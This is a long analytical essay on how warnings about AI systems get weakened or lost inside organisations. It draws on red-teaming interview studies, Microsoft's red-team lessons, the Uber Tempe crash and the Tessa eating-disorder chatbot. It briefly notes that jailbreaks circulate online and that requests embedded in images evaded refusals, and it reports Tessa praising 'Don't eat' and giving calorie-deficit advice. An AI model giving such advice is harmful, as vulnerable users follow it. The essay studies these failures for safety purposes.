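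The critics have a stronger argument about how much the delay could achieve. Withholding a model prevents harm only while nobody else can supply a similar one, and two students without a large laboratory behind them needed about six months to do so. After August, waiting probably had almost no benefit, however dangerous the model was. Before then, the case for waiting depends on how much it restricted useful work. A staged release restricts less than a cancellation, since researchers could work with the smaller versions in the meantime, and a mild precaution can be justified at a probability of harm too low to justify a severe one. OpenAI also wanted to establish the habit of pausing before models became dangerous. That is a reasonable aim, but the delay did some harm if people remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm and took the next warning less seriously.

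## What happens to red-team findings inside an organisation

In most advice experiments, an estimate goes straight from the adviser to the person who decides. A red-teamer's finding usually passes first through other people, who have goals of their own and turn it into a severity rating, a line in a summary and a task for an engineer. A decision-maker could give the right weight to everything she receives and still launch a dangerous system, because the finding never reached her or reached her in a much weaker form.

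For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China about how this works in practice. Participants tested generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) or worked closely with people who did, and all had handled harmful AI output themselves. The researchers found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and these suggested others. They left out two people who tested AI for textile factories, because a failure there would spoil cloth rather than hurt a user. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes.

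Five participants were university researchers, one was an outside expert, and the rest worked for technology companies, contractors or a government institute. Their products included a shopping site, a school tutor, a virtual fitting room and a therapy chatbot. From the transcripts, the study's researchers identified three organisational habits that weaken red teaming, which they call resistance, "mediocracy" (doing the minimum that a regulator requires) and inertia.

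### Findings that arrive too late

Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing that began just before public release. By then a serious finding means redoing finished work and perhaps missing the launch date. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the engineers who defend the system) win, to avoid trouble later. The contractor also described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

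Another contractor tested weather-prediction software. His team got in through a backdoor, paused the sensors that fed the system and fabricated reports of weather disasters. The testers had made the reports entertaining, and managers at first considered using them to promote the product on social media. When the managers understood what the attack implied, they were furious and ordered the testers to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

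This resistance probably filters findings by how hard they are to fix. A fault that an engineer can repair in an afternoon goes into the report, while one that needs a redesign meets the most resistance. The person deciding on the launch then sees a list of small, mostly solved problems and may conclude that the system has no large ones.

Quietly stopping warnings also makes silence less reassuring. In the hospital example, hearing nothing from the pharmacist lowered the probability of an injury from 2% to about 0.5%. If a supervisor stops half of such warnings, true and false alike, silence should lower it only to about 1.3%. An executive who doesn't know about the supervisor will still believe it is about 0.5%. If the supervisor stops a warning with a hint, there is no written record, so an investigator who later looks for a warning the company ignored may find that nobody wrote one.

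Testers may have a stronger position when the standard comes from outside the company, because no one can argue that the red team invented it. A woman who tested the virtual fitting room simulated crowds of users and poor network connections, and the early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements for release. She described a lot of pressure and a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

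### Testing against a list

Some organisations limit what testers can find rather than resist their findings. One government project brought in an outside specialist in risk and crisis management, who received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. His job was to write prompts to test whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list to check a bot that comments on users' posts, and they discussed only the words on the list.

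An engineer at an online retailer said that violations are common in the industry and that regulators are unlikely to single out one company. Her company therefore aimed to be the second-least compliant, she said, to keep regulators away with the least harm to customers' experience and to shareholders.

A test that checks only for banned terms can give an accurate result that still misleads. Suppose a bot that comments on social media posts produces 10,000 comments with no banned terms. A manager who reads "10,000 comments, no violations" would not learn that the bot encouraged a girl who posted about skipping meals, because it used only ordinary words. The harm was missed rather than discounted, since the test had no category for it. A product manager for a school tutor told Ren and colleagues that he also wanted his testers to look for misleading answers, which his company calls "not good"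 rather than harmful.

Fixed lists of tests are useful for comparing two versions of a system with little effort, but running them is not red teaming. Microsoft separates the two, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Partner teams run tests on standard datasets, which can only measure harms that someone has already defined, while the red team looks for new kinds of harm and for risks specific to one product. By October 2024 the red team had run more than 80 operations.

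The term "red teaming" is vague, which makes it easier to present a minimal effort as a thorough one. If a company writes only "the system passed red teaming" in a launch document, that could refer to months of open-ended attack or to an afternoon spent testing a list of words. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature, and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", though they think companies may use it effectively in private.

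### Testers who know the defences too well

Ren and colleagues use "inertia" to mean that testers find little because of how they work, which makes the system look safer than it is. One participant explained that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for mistakes in that training, so they attack where the defenders expect it.

The risk specialist described a different form of the problem. His manager told the testers to use their imaginations, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. But somebody would have to run the old attacks to know whether the engineers had fixed them. Microsoft's experience also suggests that skipping known attacks is a mistake. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones, sometimes better, and that hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online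 forums. A real attacker would probably start with the methods this team skipped.

In both cases the decision-maker receives a short list of findings and can't tell whether it is short because the system is robust or because the search was narrow. A list of what the testers tried, including the attacks that failed, would help her decide which.

Keeping testers away from developers altogether would also have drawbacks. Several participants both attacked systems and proposed repairs, and a tester who sits near the engineers can explain a finding in person instead of relying on a written report. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that a dedicated blue team work with the red team from development until the system is retired. Microsoft's team sees promise in "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue side by side. An organisation could get most of the benefits of both closeness and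 separation by keeping its own testers near the engineers and occasionally bringing in outsiders who know nothing about the defences.

### How far the Chinese interviews generalise

The sample is small and unusual. The 17 participants had an average age of 26, fifteen were men, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Five were university researchers, who seldom face a launch date. Two appear to have come from the same eight-person team, which is common when participants recruit one another.

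Only one participant was a product manager, so almost everything the study reports about managers comes from people who worked under them. The boss who wanted the blue team to win might have described that week differently. He might have thought the testers had already proved their point or were disrupting a client's service.

The list-based testing in particular probably reflects Chinese conditions, since most Western countries have no close equivalent to official lists of sensitive terms. The interviews show that these habits exist and how they work, but not how common they are, even in China. Not every organisation behaved badly. When a test user showed signs of distress at the company with the therapy chatbot, staff offered to talk face to face and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. They regarded this as a duty to people who were helping them.

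### The cost to the person who reports

Launch pressure also appears in research on large technology companies outside China. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI teams, which try to make products fairer and less harmful. Four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They contacted more than 150 people for interviews, and many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

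Ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help but lacked the authority to require changes. Product managers controlled the time and the money, and often consulted the ethics team only after a model had been trained, when a major change would delay the launch. One interviewee said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time because they had to get to launch. David Robinson made a similar complaint about the pace of launches at OpenAI.

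Companies also asked for a kind of evidence that ethics staff could rarely supply. A doctoral student interned at a company that earned money from users' engagement, where his team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. Nobody had to show that the feature was safe. In his three months there, he never saw strong enough evidence, and his team had three different bosses.

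Some staff responded by changing how they talked. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This seems to have worked for her, but it limits what staff can warn about. A shorter wait or a more accurate answer counts as a better product, but it is harder to describe a harm in those terms when it affects people who never use the product, or when users enjoy the product until it hurts them.

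Raising a concern could also damage a career. Companies judged people by their contribution to launches and headline metrics, and one interviewee said being loud about slowing things down was risky. Another, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

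Some of the Chinese testers were even easier to overrule. One red team was made up of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or sexual output. At one, managers gradually moved women into checking pornographic images because they considered them less likely to quit. A junior tester who is exhausted or afraid for her job will presumably report fewer doubts, and she is likely to leave out the ones she can't yet prove.

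A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that ethical issues rarely came up at his company because it was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including the part where he worked, for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

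These interviews have the same weakness as the Chinese ones, because people with grievances may be keener to talk, though fear and legal agreements kept some of them silent. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which 80% had made recommendations that were not implemented. The 80% covers any auditor who had seen at least some advice go unused, so companies could still have adopted most of it. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval, and they usually viewed this process favourably.

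### When expertise fails to transfer

One of Ren and colleagues' cases suggests that organisations should not always simply defer to experts. The company with the therapy chatbot invited psychologists to advise during the mock-up and testing phases, and they recommended the standard questionnaires that clinicians use to assess patients. According to an engineer who also tested the product, the questionnaires themselves were fine, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. People with possible psychological problems were impatient with the chatbot, and long assessments made some of them resistant or anxious. The company shortened the questionnaires.

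The psychologists' advice depended on conditions that held in the clinic but not in the app. A patient who has made an appointment expects to answer questions, and a clinician can explain why the questions matter or stop if the patient becomes upset. Someone who opens the app at midnight can close it instead of answering. The psychologists knew what the answers meant but had no particular experience of how people behave with chatbots, and the engineer said the psychologists were unfamiliar with how generative AI works.

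Expertise seems most likely to transfer when the expert has watched the same kind of user do the same kind of task and seen how it turned out. The hospital pharmacist who observed thirty handovers meets that test when she warns about nurses. A professor of pharmacology who has never worked a night shift would be a good judge of which missing allergy could kill a patient, but a poor judge of whether a nurse will open the chart. A company can therefore give the same person's opinion more or less weight depending on the question.

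The case is also weaker evidence against the psychologists than it first appears, because it rests on one engineer's account and complaints about length don't show that the shorter version works. Clinicians normally validate a questionnaire as a whole, and removing half the questions may make it miss some people at risk. Users can report that a form is tiring but not that it failed to detect their depression, so the company would need the psychologists again to check whether the shorter version works.

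Experts often have no chance to give that sort of advice, because developers want something simpler from them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for low-resource settings. The developers treated domain experts, including farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them standardised, repeatable tasks. When the data was poor, developers called the experts corrupt, lazy or non-compliant and tried to fix the problem through discipline. This unflattering account comes from the developers themselves, who had more reason than the experts to present the relationship well.

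Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this process deskilling, and recommend that experts help create both the datasets and the models. Deskilling matters for warnings because a radiologist whose only task is to mark tumours on scans has nowhere to write that her clinic's scanner produces blurred images, so the developer receives her labels without her objection.

Similar habits appear in published research. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) notes that machine-learning projects have deskilled groups as different as farmers and doctors. Many of the 112 academic publications it reviews never define what makes someone an expert, and the publications rarely draw on knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. It also finds that developers mostly use experts for textbook knowledge, for instance by having them label data. Low status at work makes this worse. Kawakami (2025)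 points out that people in fields such as social work have little influence over their organisations' decisions and often report that people in more powerful roles misunderstand their experience.

Closer cooperation is possible, though it takes more effort than a questionnaire. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at a private American university that was making a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in summer 2025, observed about 71 hours of its work and read its internal messages. Teaching consultants at the university helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot's answers, which gave them a say in what counted as a failure.

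Even there, the experts tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried about putting their knowledge into training data. When the team ran short of expert examples, it used data augmentation, which enlarges a dataset by producing variations of existing examples. To evaluate the chatbot, it combined expert reviews with the developers' own judgement and scores from another language model. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but a reader of the final score could easily assume that an expert had read every answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can judge simple matters such as hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where their team has relied on human specialists. A launch summary should therefore state how many answers a specialist read.

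### From a tester's notes to a closed task

A finding can lose most of its content before it reaches the people making a decision, even when nobody wants to suppress it. Suppose a red-teamer at the company that makes the hospital assistant tests it on 150 unusually long patient charts and finds that the summary leaves out an allergy for three of them. About one chart in 30 is that long. The table shows how an ordinary, well-meaning company might record the finding at each stage.

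| Stage | What someone writes down |
|---|---|
| Tester's notes | 3 of 150 very long charts lost an allergy. In all three it appeared only in a doctor's free-text notes. One was penicillin. |
| Severity rating | Medium |
| Launch summary | Rare omissions in edge cases (under 0.1% of charts) |
| Engineer's task | Show allergies at the top of the summary |
| Retest | 50 long charts, no omissions. Closed. |

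The company in this invented example may launch with the fault unfixed even though nobody lied. If a finding had a 90% chance of getting through each of six steps intact (scope, rating, summary, owner, fix and retest), it would have a 53% chance of getting through all six.

Before testing starts, somebody decides what the tester may try. Ren and colleagues report that red-teamers in industry often negotiate their plans with developers and clients. If the client had asked for 300 typical charts, only about ten would have been very long, and at a failure rate of 2% there is an 82% chance that none of those ten would have lost an allergy. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm that could occur in the real world and working backwards to its possible causes. A tester who began with "a patient gets a drug they are allergic to" would look for the charts most likely to hide an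 allergy. Problems missed because of the scope are the hardest to notice later, since there is no finding to trace.

The Microsoft paper explains why severity is hard to rate. An ordinary security flaw is usually reproducible, has an explanation and is fairly easy to rate. When a generative model produces something harmful, testers may not know how likely the same prompt is to do so again, why it happened, which other prompts would have the same effect, or whether everyone would agree that the output is harmful. Repeating the prompt can help them estimate the likelihood. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Judging the harm may require a specialist, since a tester without medical training might think a missing penicillin allergy no more serious than a missing note about hay fever. Microsoft's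 red team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for chatbots that talk to distressed users. The guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and sort potential harms by severity.

The rating "medium" then reduces all of this to one word. It can mean a frequent small nuisance or a rare fatal error, and the manager needs to know which. Keeping the count of three in 150 and the word "penicillin" next to the rating would take one more line.

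The launch summary's figure of under 0.1% is correct, since 2% of one-thirtieth is about 0.07%. But it averages the failures over all patients, when they fall on those with the longest charts, who are probably among the sickest. In a hospital group that produces a thousand summaries a night, this rate means about five missing allergies a week. The phrase "edge cases" also suggests that users behaved strangely, but the nurse did nothing unusual. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by the system, the person involved (an attacker or an ordinary user), the method, the weakness and the impact. They think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it than when an attacker provokes it. They list how to better summarise, track and communicate findings as a problem that is still open.

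The finding then needs an owner. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. This keeps testers from judging their own fixes, but the product teams also have features to finish. A reorganisation can pass the finding to someone who never met the tester. Some findings have no natural owner. Engineers can change the summary, but the pharmacist's observation that nurses don't open the chart concerns the hospital's handover routine, which no team at the developer manages.

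The engineer who receives the task copies the chart's allergy field to the top of each summary, as instructed. The summaries look much better, but the change doesn't fix the three failures, which involved allergies that appeared only in a doctor's notes. She would have known this if she had seen the tester's notes, but she had only the task. Fixes are more dependable when the cause is clear. Microsoft's testers found that a video application used an outdated component through which a malicious file could reach internal resources. The product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another test, a model that usually refused dangerous requests in typed text often complied when similar requests appeared inside an image. An engineer who received only "model gives illegal advice" might strengthen the defence against typed requests, which already worked.

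A small retest will often miss a failed repair. If the failure rate is still 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 long charts will show no omission (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The company would need about 150 charts without an omission to reduce that chance to 5%, and they should include charts like the three that failed. The testers should also run ordinary charts, in case the new list of allergies has pushed something else out of a half-page summary. Ren and colleagues describe the usual work of red-teamers as thinking of risks, designing tests, running them and proposing remedies, which doesn't include checking whether a remedy worked.

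Practitioners elsewhere treat that check as essential. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has caused no new problem, and they call red teaming without these steps "performative". Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. Sending the finding back to the tester who made it would add little work, and she knows which details the rating and the summary left out.

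A finding may also matter to companies that never see it. If the hospital assistant runs on a model that other developers use, their products may omit allergies too. Majumdar and colleagues propose standard forms for reporting flaws, and coordination centres that forward each report to subscribers to its subject, as happens with ordinary software. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its model Llama 3.3. Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from software security may not carry over to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and much depends on the people around them. A recipient might run the same 150 charts through a different product and see no failures, even though that product has the fault.

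## Warnings about the place where a system will be used

Even a finding that reaches the right engineer intact describes only how the system behaved in a test. Once the system is in use, its users, the work they do around it and the help available to them may all differ from the test conditions. People who work in that setting often notice these differences first.

The developer of the hospital assistant may have tested it with day staff who had time to read, while the night shift includes agency nurses who have never seen the ward's charts. The assistant also changes how staff work. A nurse who read the whole chart would come across an allergy that a doctor mentioned in passing. Once she reads the summary instead, the ward loses that check, although nobody decided to remove it. Fallbacks are easy to overlook because on most days nobody needs them. If the pharmacy closes at midnight, no pharmacist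 will query a wrong prescription at two in the morning. The developer may also update the model after the hospital's trial, and the trial results would then apply to a version the ward no longer uses.

Testing a model on its own reveals little about the place where it will be used, and a specialist who only labels data for the developer, or who sits on an advisory council like OpenAI's, may never see that place. Staff on a hospital ward do see it, but they know only one ward, can't inspect the software, and may fear for their jobs. Their warnings are easier to judge when investigators or reporters have later worked out what went wrong.

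### An email to Uber's executives

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and its vice-president of software, Jon Thomason. According to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, he warned that the software was dangerous and that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He also wrote that the backup drivers, who were supposed to take over in an emergency, lacked proper training and kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. Five days later one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The email became public that December. Corbett (2018) notes in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that The Information checked the email's claims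 with current and former employees.

In extracts on the news site MyJoyOnline, Miller says that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that Uber should not be hitting something every 15,000 miles. One car had driven along a sidewalk for several metres. In another incident, a vehicle in the next lane had to swerve to prevent a collision. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks.

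An Uber manager asked the company to cut its fleet by up to 85%, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also wanted a second person back in each car.

According to The Verge Today (2018), Miller also argued that a smaller fleet would not slow the software's development, because the cars already collected "more than enough data". He was therefore estimating *C*, the cost of the precaution in the rule for delaying a launch, as well as warning about *p*. If he was right, *C* was close to zero for most of the fleet, and even a small chance of a serious accident would have justified parking those cars. Executives usually know more than testers about the cost of a delay, but Miller, as a manager in test operations, was well placed to judge how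 useful the extra driving was.

The Verge Today also reports that Miller's manager assured him the company would look into the issues, and that he received no other direct response. Uber later said that its safety review after the crash had covered his concerns. Five days is a short time to answer such an email, so the lack of a reply doesn't prove that the executives ignored it. But the cars stayed on the road, and Uber could presumably have stopped all its public-road testing on 14 March, as it did on 19 March, the day after the crash.

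### What investigators found in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Shortly before 10 p.m., a modified Volvo was driving itself at 45 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.

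The system detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, too late for the car to stop within the braking limit Uber's engineers had set. To avoid violent stops after false alarms, they had programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second and leave the emergency to the backup driver. They had also programmed it not to brake at full strength just to soften a crash. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

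Uber's designers gave the software no way to represent pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The people who ran the cars knew about the hazard. Backup drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. An analyst would not have found the hazard in the accident record, which listed no pedestrian death or injury on that stretch in ten years. But after the crash the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of road without a sidewalk, though a nearby music event probably raised the number. Decorative brickwork on the median also looked like a footpath.

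Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which it said let it increase the number of test cars. The lone driver now had to look away from the road to record events, and had to stay alert while nothing happened. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and get worse as failures become rarer. The Tempe driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Anyone who had sat through a few shifts could have described how dull the work was, but someone who saw only a table of uneventful trips would have had reason to think one person was enough.

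The company's personnel records were also misleading. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The Tempe driver had a clean record and had won an award for her performance in late 2017, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her video before the crash. Uber encouraged drivers to report each other's violations, but drivers who worked alone had no colleague in the car to report them.

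The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in doing so. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona, which had no process for approving tests of self-driving cars. Uber did not need state approval to cut back to one driver per car.

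As reported, Miller's email described the conditions for an accident rather than this particular one. Almost any serious crash would have seemed to confirm it, so there is reason to be cautious about calling it prophetic. But his remedies were also broad, and one of them, a second person in the car, bears directly on this crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent it. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the television show long before then, even if their main job was to take notes.

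A smaller fleet would have reduced the danger less directly. Uber kept 40 cars in Tempe, and an 85% cut there would have left six. If the risk of a crash is proportional to the distance driven, it would also have fallen by 85%. Uber could easily have staffed six cars in pairs from its 254 backup drivers there. None of these measures would have made the software account for jaywalkers, a change Uber made afterwards. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. When the company resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored the driver's attention, and let any employee request a halt on safety grounds.

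### Tessa's trial and the helpline's callers

Uber developed its driving software and employed the people who tested it, while three organisations were involved in Tessa, a chatbot about eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, funded it in 2018. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St Louis, helped lead the team that designed it, and a company called Cass operated it.

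The researchers tested a rule-based version of Tessa, which could give only prewritten replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes its intended users as adult women at risk of developing an eating disorder. The programme had eight ten-minute conversations. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a trial of a different chatbot, reports that Tessa's programme reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women with a mean age of 21. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the reduction was still greater than in a control group after six months.

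Prewritten replies did not make every conversation safe. WHYY describes another study by the same team in which Tessa asked a user for a small healthy eating goal. The user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. Each line of the script was harmless in itself, but the writers could not foresee every answer it would follow. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was truly rule-based, because it also included a proprietary AI algorithm for more nuanced replies. The developers had published the danger signs that Tessa missed, so anyone planning to offer it more widely could have read about them.

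On 31 March 2023, NEDA told the staff and volunteers of its phone and online helpline that it would close the service and expand its use of Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year. Many were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency, and one volunteer remembered a girl who said she was 11. Few of these people would have been suitable for a trial on preventing eating disorders, since many already had one.

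The helpline's workers knew these callers from their shifts. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, tried Tessa and got links unrelated to her questions. She asked why NEDA couldn't have both a round-the-clock chatbot and a human helpline. Abbie Harper, a staff member, writes in *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that technology could help the helpline in many ways, but that only people can give support based on empathy. OnLabor (2023) reports that her union predicted the decision would cause "irreparable harm" to people with eating disorders.

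NEDA had some reason to discount these objections. The staff had just formed a union and were about to lose their jobs, and Harper's main charge was that NEDA wanted to get rid of the union. NEDA denied this and pointed to problems with the helpline. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies could take 6 to 11 days. The volunteers had no crisis training, and new legal duties to report abuse and self-harm were pushing up insurance premiums.

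It would therefore be unfair to compare Tessa with a perfect helpline, since the existing one could leave a person in distress waiting for more than a week. But NEDA's figures on the helpline's weaknesses could not show how Tessa would deal with the same callers, and Tessa's own record was too short to show it either. Global News reports that 2,500 people had used Tessa since its launch in February 2022, about as many as the helpline served in two weeks. If Tessa gave dangerous advice to one user in a thousand, NEDA could expect two or three cases among those 2,500 people, but about 70 in a year if all the helpline's callers turned to Tessa.

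### Diet tips from an eating disorders charity

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), its replies soon included advice that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell pointed out that this might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder. A tester without her experience could easily have approved the same answer as sensible.

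NEDA at first publicly denied Maxwell's account. Sarah Chase, its vice-president for communications and marketing, commented under Maxwell's post that it was "a flat out lie", according to the Daily Dot. Maxwell says that Chase asked for screenshots and then deleted the comments. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, blamed "bad actors" who were trying to trick the chatbot, according to Global News. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's opening question, which any visitor might have asked.

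More likely, Tessa was no longer the chatbot the researchers had tested. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, told WYSU that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had enabled Tessa to use generative AI to answer questions. It could now compose replies that no psychologist had written or read. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had scripted every reply because they thought AI was not ready for these users.

NEDA had also received a warning about Tessa's advice seven months earlier. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorders association in Massachusetts, reported that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and to snack on something like fruit instead of a bag of chips. NEDA forwarded her screenshots, and the passage quickly disappeared from the chatbot.

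Ostroff came much closer than the helpline's workers to naming the harm that occurred. The workers feared that people in distress would feel alone and misunderstood, but they did not predict that the chatbot would recommend a diet. Acting on their objection would have kept the helpline open, but Tessa was already online and could still have given Maxwell its tips. Ostroff had seen Tessa encourage dieting and could prove it. Deleting the passage removed her example but did not address whether Tessa might give similar advice in other words. A full review of Tessa's answers in October might have uncovered the generative feature, if Cass had installed it by then. Even if Cass had not, a review would have given NEDA a reason to ask about later changes.

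Maxwell's screenshots show that the advice was dangerous, but not whether anyone followed it. Thompson said that only a small percentage of users received it. NEDA would have had trouble counting those users from complaints, since many people with an eating disorder might see nothing wrong with a calorie target.

### Clinicians' doubts about a chatbot for waiting lists

An Australian team faced doubts from clinicians at an earlier stage, while designing a chatbot for adults waiting for eating disorder treatment. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* (2025) describes how psychologists and people with experience of an eating disorder reviewed the design. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025), which reports the randomised trial that followed, acknowledges that health professionals and recovered patients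 had concerns about the chatbot at first.

The chatbot in the trial was rule-based and offered a single 30-minute session, partly to make people more willing to start in-person treatment when a place became available. NEDA had turned to Tessa as it closed a human service, whereas these patients were still going to see a clinician. The researchers also tested the chatbot on the people it was meant for, those waiting for treatment. The psychologists and former patients eventually gave positive feedback on its tone, its content and how it managed risk.

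This doesn't prove that the clinicians' early concerns were justified, since acting on a warning can prevent the accident that might have confirmed it. Approval from people who helped with a design is also weaker evidence than approval from strangers, and the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary. But the clinicians raised their concerns when changing the chatbot only meant rewriting a script, so the concerns were easy to act on, whereas Ostroff could only complain about a service that was already running. In both cases, it is still unclear who should notice if a user gets worse in the week after a session. The software's designers can't do that alone, and a clinic with a long waiting list may not do it either.

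### Warnings that fall between vendor and deployer

Tessa's operator and the charity that offered it later disagreed about what had happened and who had agreed to it. The table gives both accounts as WYSU reported them.

| Event | Cass's account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Generative feature, 2022 | NEDA's contract included it | NEDA says nobody told it about the change, and it would have refused |
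| Snack advice, October 2022 | The advice came from the prewritten script | Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it |
| Unsuitable answer, early 2023 | The generative feature produced it, NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it at once | Thompson says she does not know which event Cass means |

NEDA also told Cheddar that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Outsiders can't settle these disputes without the contract and the chat logs. But in June 2023, eight months after Ostroff's complaint, the people responsible for Tessa still disagreed about where the snack advice had come from. That suggests nobody had traced it to its source when she reported it. The event in early 2023 is more troubling if Cass's account is correct, because NEDA would then have had direct evidence of the new feature months before Maxwell tried it.

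This problem is common when one organisation supplies a system and another offers it to users. The vendor can change the software but seldom meets the people who use it. The deployer hears their complaints but often can't see how the software produced an answer, or even which version produced it. A warning therefore reaches the deployer, which can't fix the cause and forwards the warning to a vendor that may not understand why a remark about fruit is serious. The vendor deletes the remark and the deployer closes the complaint, which are both reasonable steps, but no one checks the rest of the system.

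Sharing responsibility can make a proper investigation less likely. Suppose an organisation would properly investigate 60% of warnings if it knew that nobody else would, but only 30% if it thought a partner might. One organisation in charge would leave 40% of warnings without a proper investigation, while two deciding independently would leave 49% (0.7 × 0.7). These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen when each organisation relies too much on the other, even if neither is careless.

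The hospital pharmacist's warning would be even harder to assign to someone than Ostroff's, because there is no bad sentence that the vendor could delete. No team at the vendor manages handovers, and the hospital can reply that it bought a product the vendor had tested. But only the hospital can observe the summary and the handover together, so somebody there has to be responsible for how they work together.

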